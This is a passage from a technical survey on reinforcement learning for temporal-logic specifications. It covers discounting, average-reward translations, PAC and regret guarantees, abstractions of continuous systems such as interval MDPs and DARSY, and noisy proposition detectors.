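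With several discount factors, an optimal policy may need unlimited memory. In one example, the agent waits for a random time and then decides how long to stay in a second state before moving on. The best length of stay grows with the wait, so the agent must count the waiting steps without any upper limit. A nearly optimal policy needs only finite memory.

The PAC guarantee still holds, but for a different objective. Under F_λ goal with λ = 0.99, the one-step route scores 0.891 and the 20-step route 0.818, so choosing the one-step route, which was a mistake under F goal, is now correct. The change can be more serious for safety. Under G_λ safe, a robot that is certain to crash at step 500 scores 0.993, while a robot that crashes at once with probability 0.01 and otherwise never crashes scores 0.99. The certain crash scores higher, although the two robots satisfy the LTL formula G safe with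 probabilities 0 and 0.99. No run satisfies the contradiction G p ∧ F ¬p, but an agent that keeps p true for 69 steps and then makes it false scores about 0.5 on the discounted version with λ = 0.99.

Discounted LTL suits tasks where an early success is worth more or a late failure does less harm. A user who wants the original formula can move λ closer to 1, but how close it has to be depends on how long events take in the unknown environment.

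### A translation to average reward

Average reward over an infinite run does not depend on how early the agent succeeds. If a reward machine gives a reward of 1 at every step after the agent has reached the goal, the one-step route averages 0.9 and the 20-step route averages 1. Alur and colleagues showed in 2021 that this translation preserves optimality for reachability, and giving a reward of 1 at every step until the first violation does the same for safety.

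They also showed that the approach fails for G F check if the machine reads only labels. Such a machine must give a higher average reward for constant checks than for none. A run with one check every million steps also satisfies the formula, but it earns almost the same average reward as a run with no checks. A policy that checks constantly with probability 0.99, and otherwise never, therefore earns more on average than one that is certain to check once every million steps. Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine that also reads the environment's states and actions could do better.

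*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le et al., 2024) proves that a reward machine can turn any omega-regular objective into an average reward before the model is known, while preserving optimality. The machine needs memory. Suppose the task is "visit the petrol station exactly once" and the reward depends only on the current transition. A car that makes one visit and then stays at home forever has the same average reward as a car that never leaves home.

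The construction is easiest to follow when the transition graph is known. The designer computes accepting end components of the product and fixes one action for each state in them. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent is in such a component and takes the fixed actions. If the agent deviates, it receives no reward from then on. Without this rule, the agent could collect the full reward while staying in a part of the component where it never performs the required checks.

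When the graph is unknown, the machine records every transition the agent has made and applies the same rule to the graph observed so far. After each new transition, it recomputes the components and cancels any earlier penalty. The machine may reward the agent for a while in a set of states that has an undiscovered exit, but temporary rewards do not affect the average over an infinite run. With probability 1, the agent eventually sees every transition that its repeated actions can produce, and any set that still looks like an accepting end component after that is one.

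This machine is correct for the example of t₁ and u₁ from the previous section, whether the unknown probability β of returning from u₁ is zero or just very small. If β is zero, the agent never returns and the long-run average is 0. If β is one in a million, the agent may wait a million steps for its first return, but it earns 1 per step from then on, so the average over the infinite run is 1.

Its size is a serious drawback. With a two-state automaton, the product in the running example has 36 conceivable transitions, so there are 2^36 possible records, or about 69 billion. When the graph is known, a machine about the size of the automaton is enough.

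The translation is also robust, since a policy within ε of the best average reward is within ε of the best satisfaction probability. This is compatible with the 2021 theorem against robust reductions, which applies only if the new objective tolerates small errors in the transition probabilities, as discounted reward does but average reward does not. The translation therefore needs no conditions on the environment, but the learner still has no PAC guarantee, because none exists for average reward. Le and colleagues instead prove that a learner can converge to an optimal policy in the limit.

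## Guarantees that hold only in the limit

A learner that never has to stop does not need to know how many samples are enough. In the running example, it can guess until the agent first leaves g and choose the right action from then on. If p is positive, the agent eventually leaves g with probability 1. If p is zero, no policy reaches h, so every guess is optimal. In both cases, the learner ends up with an optimal policy without any information about p.

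This property is called convergence in the limit. If π_n is the policy that the learner outputs at iteration n, then

V^π_n → V* as n → ∞, with probability 1.

Unlike convergence in the limit, a PAC guarantee comes with a number of samples after which the user can stop. For p = 0.000001, the learner above guesses for a million attempts on average, and it can never work out during that time how many are left.

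Le and colleagues' translation to average reward gives this kind of convergence for every omega-regular objective. For reachability, Palasamudram and colleagues prove the stronger result that, with probability 1, there is a stage after which every policy is exactly optimal. They argue that reachability is the core of the general problem, since any omega-regular objective reduces to reaching the states from which success is certain. But finding those states requires the transition graph, so a learner would have to keep recomputing them from the transitions it has seen.

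### Bounded value iteration

A planner also needs a stopping rule, and the staged algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues uses the planner's. Ordinary value iteration starts with V = 1 at the targets and 0 elsewhere, then applies the equation for V repeatedly. The values rise towards the correct ones, but nothing in them shows how close they are. In the running example with p = 0.000001, the first round raises V(g) from 0 to 0.000001, and each later round adds slightly less. A program that stops when a round changes V by less than 0.00001 stops after the first round and returns 0.000001, although the correct value is 1. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), nobody knew a sound stopping rule for reachability until a few years earlier, and until then all model checkers used best-effort methods without guarantees.

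Bounded value iteration, from the first section, keeps both a lower and an upper bound and stops when the two are close. In the example, with a tolerance of 0.1, the upper bound for g stays at 1, so the program runs for about 2.3 million rounds until the lower bound passes 0.9.

Only end components can keep the bounds from meeting. According to *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025), the upper bound's equation has a solution above the true value if and only if end components are present. A planner has the graph, so it can collapse them first.

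### Guessing p_min in stages

A learner that knew p_min could identify the end components from samples. The staged algorithm guesses p_min instead and lowers the guess at every stage. In stage k, the guess, the tolerance ε_k and the permitted failure probability δ_k are all 1/2^k. Each stage has four steps:

1. Simulate N_k runs and add the observed transitions to the counts from earlier stages. The agent takes a random action with a fixed probability μ and otherwise an action that looked best in the previous stage.
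2. Find the sets of states that the agent has never left. Accept one as an end component if the agent has tried every staying action often enough to reveal an exit of probability 1/2^k, and collapse it.
3. Reset all bounds and run bounded value iteration for 2^k · |S| rounds, using the cautious transition estimates of Ashok and colleagues.
4. Output the policy that is best according to the upper bounds.

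Suppose p_min is 0.01. The guess is still too high at stage 6, where it is about 0.016. At stage 7 it drops to about 0.008 and is valid from then on. The PAC guarantee for known p_min then applies, so for every k ≥ 7 the policy from stage k is within 1/2^k of optimal with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.

A shrinking tolerance eventually forces the policy to be exactly optimal. Only finitely many deterministic policies depend on the current state alone, so a positive gap separates the best value from the next best. If one route succeeds with probability 0.9 and another always succeeds, the gap is 0.1. From stage 4 on, the tolerance is at most 1/16, so only the certain route is good enough.

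Individual stages can still fail because of unlucky samples. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events occur. The failure probabilities from stage 7 on add up to at most 1/64, so there is at least a 98 per cent chance that none of these stages fails. If every stage had a 5 per cent chance of failing, the sum would be infinite and the lemma would not apply.

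Palasamudram and colleagues also bound the gap from below. If D is the largest common denominator of any action's transition probabilities, two policies with different values differ by at least

(2D)^(−2·|A|·|S|) · 2^(−2·|S|).

In the running example with p = 0.01, D is 100 and the bound is about 4 × 10⁻³⁰. The tolerance doesn't get that small until stage 98, even though the real gap is 1. Knowing D would not help a user much anyway, because it implies p_min ≥ 1/D, which is enough for a PAC guarantee from the start.

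The learner cannot detect when its guess has become valid. If p is 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the guess is too high until stage 20. At stage 7, where the test has a permitted error of 1/128, an action passes as staying after 619 trials without an exit. The chance of missing the exit in that many trials is about 0.2 per cent for p = 0.01 and 99.9 per cent for p = 0.000001. If the exit is missed, the algorithm collapses g and sets both bounds to 0, the same silent error as with an overstated p_min. Resetting the bounds at every stage lets the algorithm recover later, but a user who stopped at stage 7 would have a wrong answer that looks certain because the bounds match.

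### Why no stopping rule can certify the policy

A stopping rule that always stopped within a fixed number of samples and guaranteed a near-optimal policy would make the learner a PAC algorithm, which the impossibility theorem rules out. Removing the fixed limit doesn't help if the rule must still stop eventually in every environment, because a rule that stops when p is zero also stops too early when p is tiny.

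Suppose such a rule is supposed to guarantee a policy within 0.1 of optimal with 90 per cent probability, and that when p = 0 it has a 90 per cent chance of stopping within 10,000 attempts. When p = 0.000001, it then has at least an 89 per cent chance of stopping before the agent has left g, and the learner fails at least 44 per cent of the time in one of the two worlds of the running example. If the rule waits longer before stopping, the same failure occurs at a smaller p.

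A program still has to stop at some point, so the implementation by Palasamudram and colleagues uses two heuristics. It stops when the interval at the initial state shrinks by no more than a chosen threshold from one stage to the next, but only after a minimum number of stages, because on some benchmarks the interval doesn't start to shrink until late.

They also had to replace N_k, whose theoretical value they call "astronomically large". The proof asks for

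32 · ln(2/δ_P) · r² / (ε_k² · p_k^(2r))

samples of each relevant action, where p_k is the guess, δ_P is the permitted error for a single estimate and r is a number of steps long enough to capture nearly all successful runs. Even if ten steps were enough, this would come to more than 10^50 samples at stage 7. The implementation instead lets N_k grow with k² and with the number of states discovered, and the proof does not cover that version.

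The learner worked well on nine standard benchmarks, finding good policies long before it had any evidence that they were good. In the median case, the policy's success probability settled at stage 2, when the guess for p_min was still 1/4. On a dining-philosophers model, the bounds began to close only around stage 16. On rabin.3, a model with 27,766 states, the learner had seen only 3.9 per cent of the states when it found a policy that always succeeds.

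### Q-learning without a discount factor

Chang and Bansal later presented Quasar, which converges in the limit for reachability without building a model. It is Q-learning with the discount factor removed. The learner fixes the value of target states at 1 and of all other terminal states at 0. After each move from s to s′ under action a, it updates

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ),

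where the step size α shrinks as the learner tries the pair more often.

Q-learning normally converges because an exact update, one that averages over all next states, multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Without discounting this factor is 1, so the errors need not shrink. Chang and Bansal recover the shrinkage by measuring each state's error relative to T_s, the largest expected number of steps from s to a terminal state under any policy. One move uses up one step, so the average of T over the next states is at most T_s − 1. If the error in every state is at most c·T_s, an exact update therefore reduces it to at most c·(T_s − 1). The relative error shrinks by a factor of at most

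β = 1 − 1/T_max,

where T_max is the largest T_s. Real updates use a single sampled next state, but the resulting noise averages out if the learner tries every pair infinitely often and lowers α at a suitable rate, for example as 1/n on the n-th trial.

In the running example, T_max is 1/p and β is 1 − p. Halving the error takes 69 exact updates when p = 0.01 and about 693,000 when p = 0.000001. The proof does not require the learner to know β, but without it nobody can calculate when the estimates will be accurate.

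Quasar stores one value and one counter for each state-action pair, whereas a full table of transition probabilities needs an entry for every possible next state of each pair. Quasar saves less memory when most of those entries are zero, because the table can be replaced by a list of the transitions that exist. The rabin.3 model has 45,636 state-action pairs and 137,802 transitions, so this list is about three times as long as Quasar's table of values.

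Chang and Bansal tested Quasar on the same nine models, from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, and gave each run up to 36 hours. Their variant waits until a run ends, then applies its updates in reverse order, so that a success at the end immediately affects the estimate at the start. The order matters a great deal. On firewire, where the goal is 76 steps away, the version that updates after every move still had an error of 1, the maximum, after 280 million samples. The table gives the median number of samples after which the estimated value stayed within 0.01 of the true value.

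| Benchmark | Best success probability | Quasar | Staged algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ij.3 | 1 | 5 | 28 million |
| rabin.3 | 1 | 7 | 930 million |
| firewire | 1 | 215 | not reached |
| pacman | 0.551 | 10,000 | not reached |
| csma | 0.5 | 10 million | not reached |
| zeroconf | 0.00002 | 1 | not reached |

The smallest numbers in the table are weak evidence of learning. Chang and Bansal explain the results on the six benchmarks with an optimum of 1 by a theorem about environments in which every reachable terminal state is a target. The first update of a pair has α = 1, so one successful run copies the value 1 back to the start. But if the agent cannot avoid terminating and every ending is a success, all policies are optimal. On zeroconf, Quasar's final error equals the true value of 0.00002, so its estimate was still at its starting value of 0. Pacman and csma are the more demanding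 tests.

The comparison also concerns value estimates, not policies. The staged algorithm's entry is based on the midpoint of its interval, which can be far from the true value even when the algorithm's policy is already optimal. In Palasamudram and colleagues' experiments, the policy on rabin.3 had settled after about 450,000 samples.

### Can a learner remove end components it cannot see?

Quasar's proof requires T_s to be finite, so the environment must not have end components among its non-terminal states. Choosing a policy also requires this assumption. Suppose a state offers the actions "wait", which changes nothing, and "go", which leads to the target. Both have a true value of 1, because the agent can still go after waiting, so a policy that picks an action with the highest value may wait forever.

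Collapsing each end component into a single state turns any MDP into one that satisfies the assumption. Chang and Bansal did this for csma, pacman and zeroconf before training, but it requires knowing the transition graph. In the running example, a learner would have to decide whether g is an end component, which means deciding whether p is zero, so it cannot collapse the end components in advance with any guarantee.

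The learner could, however, collapse the components of the graph observed so far and redo this whenever a new transition appears. A finite environment has finitely many transitions, so if the learner keeps restarting and trying everything, the observed graph changes only finitely often. After the last change the graph is correct, and Quasar's assumption would hold from then on. This suggests that the learner can still converge in the limit without being given the graph. But it would have to store the observed transitions, which gives up part of the memory saving, and it would need a way to move around inside a component to reach the state where a chosen exit begins. Chang and Bansal have not proved such a result, and they call arbitrary MDPs the most pressing next step.

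### Counting the losses along the way

Convergence in the limit allows any number of bad policies before the good ones. Regret measures what they cost. Over K episodes it is the total shortfall

R(K) = Σ ( V* − V^π_k ), for k from 1 to K,

and a learner is regret-free if R(K)/K tends to 0. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the first such algorithm for LTL. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret grows no faster than √K, apart from logarithmic factors.

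The core of the algorithm handles tasks in which the agent must reach a goal and avoid bad states. Like R-MAX, it is optimistic. Before each episode, it picks the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data and follows the best policy for them. The agent restarts whenever it hits a bad state. Episode k has a deadline, chosen so that under the favourable model the agent misses it with probability at most 1/√k. Each episode that overruns adds at most 1 to the total loss, and the number of overruns in K episodes grows roughly as √K.

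For general LTL, the algorithm first learns the transition graph and then treats accepting end components as the goal. This step needs p_min, so the method's guarantee is conditional. The method also assumes a finite environment, a fixed initial state and resets. As written, it tests only maximal end components. For example, if an agent can move freely between an "up" state and a "down" state, or stay in either, it can satisfy F G up by staying in the "up" state. But the two states form one maximal component, which the algorithm classifies as bad because it contains the "down" state. Testing the smaller components inside it, as planners do, would correct this.

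The proven bound is loose. For the running example with p = 0.01, it guarantees an average regret below 0.1 only after roughly 50 billion episodes. In a test on a small grid, the average regret fell sharply within the first few episodes, although Majumdar and colleagues had given the learner the transition graph.

Palasamudram and colleagues object that a regret-free learner may output infinitely many non-optimal policies. Suppose a learner outputs the worst possible policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and an optimal one otherwise. After a million episodes it has failed 1,000 times, so its average regret is at most 0.001 and still falling, yet the failures never end. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) proves that this can happen with learners that meet standard regret bounds for tasks of fixed length. It also shows that a PAC learner may stay ε/2 below optimal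 in every episode, so neither guarantee implies convergence. The paper proposes a stronger guarantee, Uniform-PAC, which limits the number of episodes more than ε below optimal for every ε at once and implies both convergence and low regret. Because Uniform-PAC includes an ordinary PAC guarantee, it is unattainable for tasks without a deadline unless the learner has further facts.

The objection is correct, but convergence in the limit is weaker in another respect. If the policies converge to optimal, their average regret also tends to 0, but nobody can calculate how fast. Majumdar and colleagues can calculate a rate because they know p_min, and they propose to stop learning when the bound on average regret is small enough. The last policy may still be a bad one, so a user who wants to deploy a policy can instead draw one at random from all K. Its expected shortfall is exactly the average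 regret.

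## Continuous and very large state spaces

The learners in the previous sections keep a count or a value for every state and action. A robot whose position is a pair of real numbers almost never returns to exactly the same position, so most counts would never exceed 1. Some finite state spaces are also too large to list. A greyscale camera image of 84 by 84 pixels can take more than 10^16,000 values.

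The synthesis algorithm relies on finiteness to list the product states. It also relies on finiteness to guarantee that the search for end components stops, since there are finitely many actions to delete, and that p_min exists, since a finite list of positive numbers has a smallest member. Tools for continuous systems therefore begin by building a finite abstraction.

### Cutting a known system into cells

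A model of a continuous system is usually a function that computes the next state from the current state, the action and a random disturbance. An abstraction tool divides the state space into cells and treats each cell as one abstract state, with one more state for everything outside the grid. All points in a cell need the same labels, because the automaton's next state depends on which propositions hold there. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that adds grid lines along the edges of labelled regions for this reason.

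Assigning transition probabilities to the cells is harder. Suppose a robot moves on a track from 0 to 1, divided into two cells at 0.5. An action moves the robot 0.3 to the right, or to the end of the track if that is closer. From the left cell, the robot crosses into the right cell exactly when its position is at least 0.2. If a tester places the robot uniformly at random in the left cell, it crosses in 60 per cent of trials. If the robot always enters the left cell at 0.1, it never crosses on the first step and always crosses on the second.

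The cells no longer have the Markov property, which requires the probabilities of the next state to depend only on the current state and action. The probabilities of the next cell also depend on where the robot entered the current cell and how long it has been there.

More samples do not fix this, because with uniform sampling the observed frequency converges to 0.6. A planner that uses 0.6 as the transition probability predicts that the robot is still in the left cell after two steps with probability 0.16, but the true probability is 0 from every starting point. If someone puts the robot back at 0.1 after every failed attempt, the planner predicts that the robot eventually crosses with probability 1, although it never does. The PAC theorems of the earlier sections do not cover this case because they assume the Markov property.

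### Intervals instead of single probabilities

A sound abstraction gives each transition an interval of probabilities, which makes it an interval MDP. Interval MDPs are a special case of the robust MDPs introduced earlier, in which an adversary picks the probabilities again at every step. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) defines the interval's endpoints as the smallest and largest transition probabilities over all points in the cell.

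On the track, the interval for crossing is [0, 1]. For the robot that enters at 0.1, the adversary can reproduce the real behaviour by choosing 0 on the first step and 1 on the second. Since the adversary can reproduce every real run, the lowest probability of success it can force is a lower bound on the real probability.

This approach is safe but can be too cautious. The adversary can also choose 0 forever, so the guaranteed probability of ever reaching the right cell is 0, although the real robot always gets there within two steps. Splitting each cell in half solves the problem. From [0, 0.25), the robot moves to [0.3, 0.55), which overlaps the cell [0.25, 0.5) and the right half of the track. From [0.25, 0.5), it always crosses into the right half. The adversary can now delay the robot by at most one step, so the guaranteed probability of reaching the right half is 1.

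Shrinking the cells increases their number much faster in higher dimensions. Ten cells per dimension give 100 cells in two dimensions and a million in six. An interval for every pair of cells in the six-dimensional case would mean a trillion intervals for each action.

### When smaller cells do not help

Even with a fully known model, smaller cells may not tighten the bounds. In *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) study a common way to compute the intervals. For each small set of disturbances, the tool computes the region that the robot can reach from anywhere in the cell. The set's probability counts towards the lower bound for a target cell if the region lies inside that cell, and towards the upper bound if the region touches it. They prove that if the system can move points further apart, the bounds may stay useless however small the cells are.

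An action that doubles all distances and then adds a uniformly random shift shows why. For each shift, the region reachable from a cell is two cells wide, so it never fits inside one cell and every lower bound is 0. It usually touches three cells, so the upper bounds add up to about 3 instead of 1. If half of the possible landing cells belong to the goal, the real probability of success is 0.5. But the upper bounds of the other half add up to about 1.5, so the adversary can put all the probability there and the guaranteed value is 0. Halving the cell width halves each upper bound but doubles the number of cells, so the total stays the same.

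A set-valued MDP avoids this repeated counting. It records the probability of each set of disturbances and the cluster of cells that set may lead to, and the adversary can choose only cells within that cluster. In the example, the adversary can then shift probability by no more than a few cells, which matters less as the cells shrink. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that these bounds converge to the optimal probability for formulas with a deadline if the disturbances are bounded. In a temperature-control test with a 20-step deadline, the gap between the bounds shrank to within 2 per cent after eight refinements, while the gap of the interval abstraction did not improve.

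### What replaces p_min and the recurrence time

A learner has to estimate the intervals from samples and, as in the finite case, needs some further fact about the environment. The facts used in the finite case do not carry over to continuous spaces. With Gaussian noise, a robot can reach any cell from any other, but a jump of ten standard deviations has a probability of about 10⁻²³. A lower bound p_min on the positive transition probabilities that covers such jumps is too small to be useful, and it shrinks further as the cells get smaller. The recurrence time is the number of steps until a run has visited every state in its final set twice, which never happens if the set contains infinitely many positions.

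Most recent work uses a Lipschitz constant instead. A system has Lipschitz constant L if any two states a distance d apart lead to states at most L·d apart under the same action and disturbance. The constant is 1 for the robot on the track and 2 for the action that doubles distances. A single observed transition then limits where the robot could have gone from every other point in the cell. Without such a limit, the robot might behave differently on a strip of floor so narrow that the samples have missed it, as they missed the exit from g in the running example.

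The user must supply L, which Badings and colleagues suggest obtaining from expert knowledge, worst-case reasoning about a model with unknown parameters, or statistical estimates, which need smoothness assumptions of their own. If the user's value is too small, the certified probability may be too high, and the output will not reveal the error. Some systems have no finite L. For example, a ball that just touches a wall bounces back, while one that passes slightly to the side continues.

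Other methods require different prior knowledge. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023) assumes known linear dynamics and estimates only the effect of the noise. Some researchers fit the dynamics with Gaussian process regression, which gives an uncertainty estimate with each prediction, but the guarantee then depends on assumptions about the regression model. A bound on the size of the disturbances also helps because it can rule out some transitions completely.

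### Learning the intervals from samples

The method of Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, which DARSY builds on, needs only a Lipschitz constant and observed transitions. For each cell and action, DARSY proceeds as follows:

1. Draw M transitions that start in the cell.
2. Draw a box around each observed next state, extending in every direction by L times the distance from the starting point to the furthest point of the cell. Under the same disturbance, every other point in the cell would also have landed in this box.
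3. For each target cell, count the boxes that lie entirely inside it and the boxes that touch it.
4. Turn the first count into a lower bound on the transition probability and the second into an upper bound, using the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for the probability behind a series of yes-or-no trials.

The tool divides the permitted error probability β among all the intervals, so that they are all correct with probability at least 1 − β. It then forms the product with the specification's automaton and computes the best policy against the adversary.

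Suppose a model has a million intervals and β is 0.001, which leaves an error probability of 10⁻⁹ for each interval. If 600 of 1,000 boxes lie inside the target cell and 700 touch it, the interval is about 0.50 to 0.78. With 100,000 samples in the same proportions, it narrows to about 0.59 to 0.71. More samples cannot narrow it beyond 0.6 to 0.7, because the remaining width comes from the size of the cell. Smaller cells would reduce this width, but each new cell needs its own samples.

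The user of such a tool chooses the confidence level 1 − β but not the accuracy. The tool returns a policy and a number λ such that, with probability at least 1 − β, the policy satisfies the specification with probability at least λ. Since λ may be 0, the impossibility theorem does not rule out this guarantee, just as it does not rule out the algorithm of Ashok and colleagues.

### How much the samples can certify

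Nazeri, Badings and colleagues tested the method on a car that must reach a goal in a small maze, without a deadline. They used 200 million sampled transitions and 144 cells, and building the abstraction took about 72 minutes. The probability that all the intervals are correct is at least 95 per cent. They had to split each cell further when computing the intervals, because the guarantee was otherwise vacuous.

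DARSY is much faster. Badings and colleagues ran it on 13 benchmarks with one to four dimensions, at a confidence level of 99.9 per cent. The table gives the certified success probability for four of them, for each number of samples per cell and action. The last column gives the success rate in 1,000 simulated runs of the policy learned from the smallest sample.

| Task | Dimensions | Cells | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples | Simulated success (1,000 samples) |
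|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | 250,500 | 0.055 | 0.770 | 0.974 | 1.000 |
| Steered vehicle | 3 | 127,500 | 0.356 | 0.918 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Temperature control | 4 | 20,736 | 0.617 | 0.958 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Pendulum, Gaussian noise | 2 | 40,200 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.622 | 0.108 |

On the first three tasks, the policy was already good at the smallest sample size, and more samples mainly improved the certificate. On the pendulum, the intervals were so wide that every action looked equally bad in the worst case, so the policy was poor.

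The largest sample for the mountain car has about 75 billion transitions. A laptop generated them and built the abstraction in 17 minutes, but a physical car could not generate that many transitions in that time. The experiments also started every transition at the centre of a chosen cell, which requires a generative model, because an agent without one would have to travel to each cell.

DARSY can also bound the probability of landing in a block of neighbouring cells, which limits the repeated counting described above. On a one-dimensional temperature task with 100,000 samples, this raised the certified probability from 0 to 0.738. On most other benchmarks the gain was a few per cent or less.

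Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, reduce the number of intervals by treating each coordinate separately. With κ cells along each of n axes, an ordinary abstraction stores 2κ^(2n) bounds per action, and theirs stores 2nκ^(n+1). For ten cells along each of six axes, this reduces the number of bounds per action from two trillion to 120 million, although there are still a million cells. The method requires the noise to be independent across coordinates. A gust of wind that pushes a drone north and east at the same time would violate this requirement. They prove that without independence, no choice of separate intervals can make the abstraction sound.

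Their hardest test, a robot with two position and two velocity coordinates, needed 810,000 cells, and the ordinary method ran out of memory. At 95 per cent confidence, the factored method certified a success probability of 50 per cent with 1,000 samples per cell and action, and 87 per cent with 25,000. The larger run took about 2.3 hours.

### Why "always safe" gets a guaranteed value of zero

A transition that never appears in the sample still gets a positive upper bound on its probability. With an error probability of 10⁻⁹ per interval, the bound is about 2.1 per cent after 1,000 samples and 0.021 per cent after 100,000. If the unseen transition leads to an unsafe cell, the adversary can assign it this probability at every step. With 100,000 samples, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is then about 81 per cent over 1,000 steps, 12 per cent over 10,000 steps and 0 over an infinite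 run.

Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues prove that this happens for G safe under every policy and with any amount of data, even if the real system is almost certain to stay safe forever. They also give a quick test on the automaton that identifies every specification with this problem in advance. The remedy again requires outside knowledge. If the user knows a limit on the size of the disturbances, the tool can set the upper bound for sufficiently distant cells to zero.

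Tasks that end at a goal suffer less, because the adversary has no more chances once the robot arrives. But the number of steps still matters. Badings and colleagues attribute the low early bounds for the mountain car to the many steps needed to reach the top of the hill.

### Neural policies on the product

An arm with six joints has six angles and six velocities, so a grid with ten cells per dimension would have a trillion cells. Deep reinforcement learning avoids the grid by using a neural network to compute values or actions directly from the continuous state. For a temporal specification, the network's input is a state of the product MDP, so one network can learn different behaviour for different stages of the task.

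The main practical obstacle is that rewards derived from an automaton are rare. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, extract a list of subgoals and a safety condition from each automaton state. When an attempt misses its subgoal, the learner relabels it as a successful attempt to reach the place the robot did reach, so it can learn from failures too. A second network predicts whether an action will ever lead to a violation of the safety condition, and the policy picks the most promising action that this network classifies as safe. They report better results than earlier methods on several continuous control tasks, and ran a learned policy on a real six-joint arm in a cluttered, cabinet-like space. But the safety constraint is guaranteed to hold only at the optimum, and the trained network can misclassify actions.

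Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, use a simulator that also returns derivatives, which show how a small change in an action would change the next state. An ordinary label jumps from false to true at a boundary and is constant everywhere else, so its derivatives don't show the learner how to improve. They replace it with a soft label between 0 and 1 that increases as the robot approaches the boundary. The reward then changes gradually with the actions, and the method achieved up to twice the returns of versions with ordinary labels. However, it needs derivatives as well as samples, and a physical robot does not supply them.

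Both methods train a policy for one specification, whereas DeepLTL, which Mathias Jackermeier and Alessandro Abate published in 2025, trains a single policy for many. The policy's input includes a sequence of propositions that would take the automaton to acceptance, so a user can give it a new formula without retraining.

### Which proofs a neural network removes

Results about the reward itself mostly remain valid in these spaces, because they compare the exact values of policies and don't depend on how a learner stores its estimates. For example, the limit result for state-dependent discounting still holds in the work of Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, who also bound the error that soft labels add. However, some earlier results guarantee an exactly optimal policy once a parameter passes a threshold. These guarantees rely on a positive gap in value between the best policy and the next best, which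 may not exist when there are infinitely many policies.

Most of the proofs about learning fail in continuous state spaces. R-MAX and ω-PAC treat a state-action pair as known after enough visits, but in a continuous space the agent hardly ever visits the same pair twice. The convergence proof for Quasar, the undiscounted form of Q-learning, assumes that the learner can correct one value without changing the others. In a neural network all states share weights, so an update for one state also changes the estimates for others.

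Sharing a single weight is enough to make the estimates diverge. Suppose a learner estimates the value of state A as w and the value of state B as 2w. A leads to B, and no state ever gives a reward, so the correct answer is w = 0. After each move from A to B, Q-learning changes w to

w + α(γ · 2w − w) = w · (1 + α(2γ − 1)).

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098. If the learner keeps updating only on this move, w grows from 1 to about 11,500 after 100 updates. With a table, the estimate for B would stay fixed, and the learner would move its estimate for A towards 0.99 times that value. Practical algorithms reduce the danger by updating on a wide mix of past transitions and by computing the target from an older copy of the network, but these measures do not restore the general proof.

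Once training stops, a user can still test the policy. Its runs are then independent samples, so 185 are again enough to estimate its success probability to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. This number does not depend on the dimension of the state space or the size of the network. But every test run has to end, so the estimate applies only to a specification with a deadline. It also does not show how much better another policy could be.

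## Propositions read from noisy detectors

A tester has to know which propositions were true in each test run to count how many runs satisfied a specification. The learners so far also had this information, from a correct labelling function. In a simulator, a program can look up the robot's position or the colour of a traffic light. A physical robot has to infer them from camera images and other sensor readings, and sometimes gets them wrong.

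### How one wrong label persists

Suppose a robot must fetch coffee and take it to an office. Its automaton has the states "no coffee", "has coffee" and "delivered". If the detector misses the coffee machine, the robot can wait there until the detector responds. But if the detector reports coffee where there is none, the automaton moves to "has coffee", and no later label moves it back. The robot then goes to the office empty-handed, and the automaton moves to "delivered". If false alarms occur independently in 1 per cent of steps, the probability of at least one within 100 steps is 63 per cent.

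For a safety specification, missed detections and false alarms both have lasting effects. If the detector misses a crash, the automaton stays in its accepting state. A false alarm moves it to permanent rejection, where every action is worth 0, so safe actions are valued no higher than unsafe ones. If a learner reuses each transition to update every automaton state, a wrong label also enters all of those updates.

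Even a good detector produces many false alarms when the event is rare. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grid with coffee in 2 of its 108 cells and a sensor that is right 99 per cent of the time. In 10,800 readings spread evenly over the grid, the sensor correctly detects coffee 198 times and gives 106 false alarms, so only 65 per cent of its detections are correct.

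### What changes when the labels are hidden

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) studies this problem in a "noisy reward machine environment". The true labelling function determines the rewards, but the agent never sees its output. Instead, the agent has a detector that estimates this output from the history of observations and actions, and the estimate may be wrong. The agent receives the true rewards during training, but after deployment it has only its observations and the detector.

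They prove that this problem is equivalent to a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations that may not reveal the full state. The POMDP's state is a pair (s, u), where s is the environment state and u is the reward machine's state, which the agent never observes directly. When the environment moves from s to s′, the machine moves from u according to the true label of that transition.

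The detector is not part of the POMDP. It computes its output from the history, so a policy with memory could compute the same output. A better detector can make learning much easier, but it never changes the best achievable return.

Li and colleagues also compare this agent with one that sees the true labels. If the agent observes the full environment state, hiding the labels does not change optimal behaviour. The labels are then a fixed function of the states and actions in the history, so for every policy that uses labels, another policy acts identically using only the history. The theorem guarantees that such a policy exists, but a learner still has to find it without knowing the labelling function.

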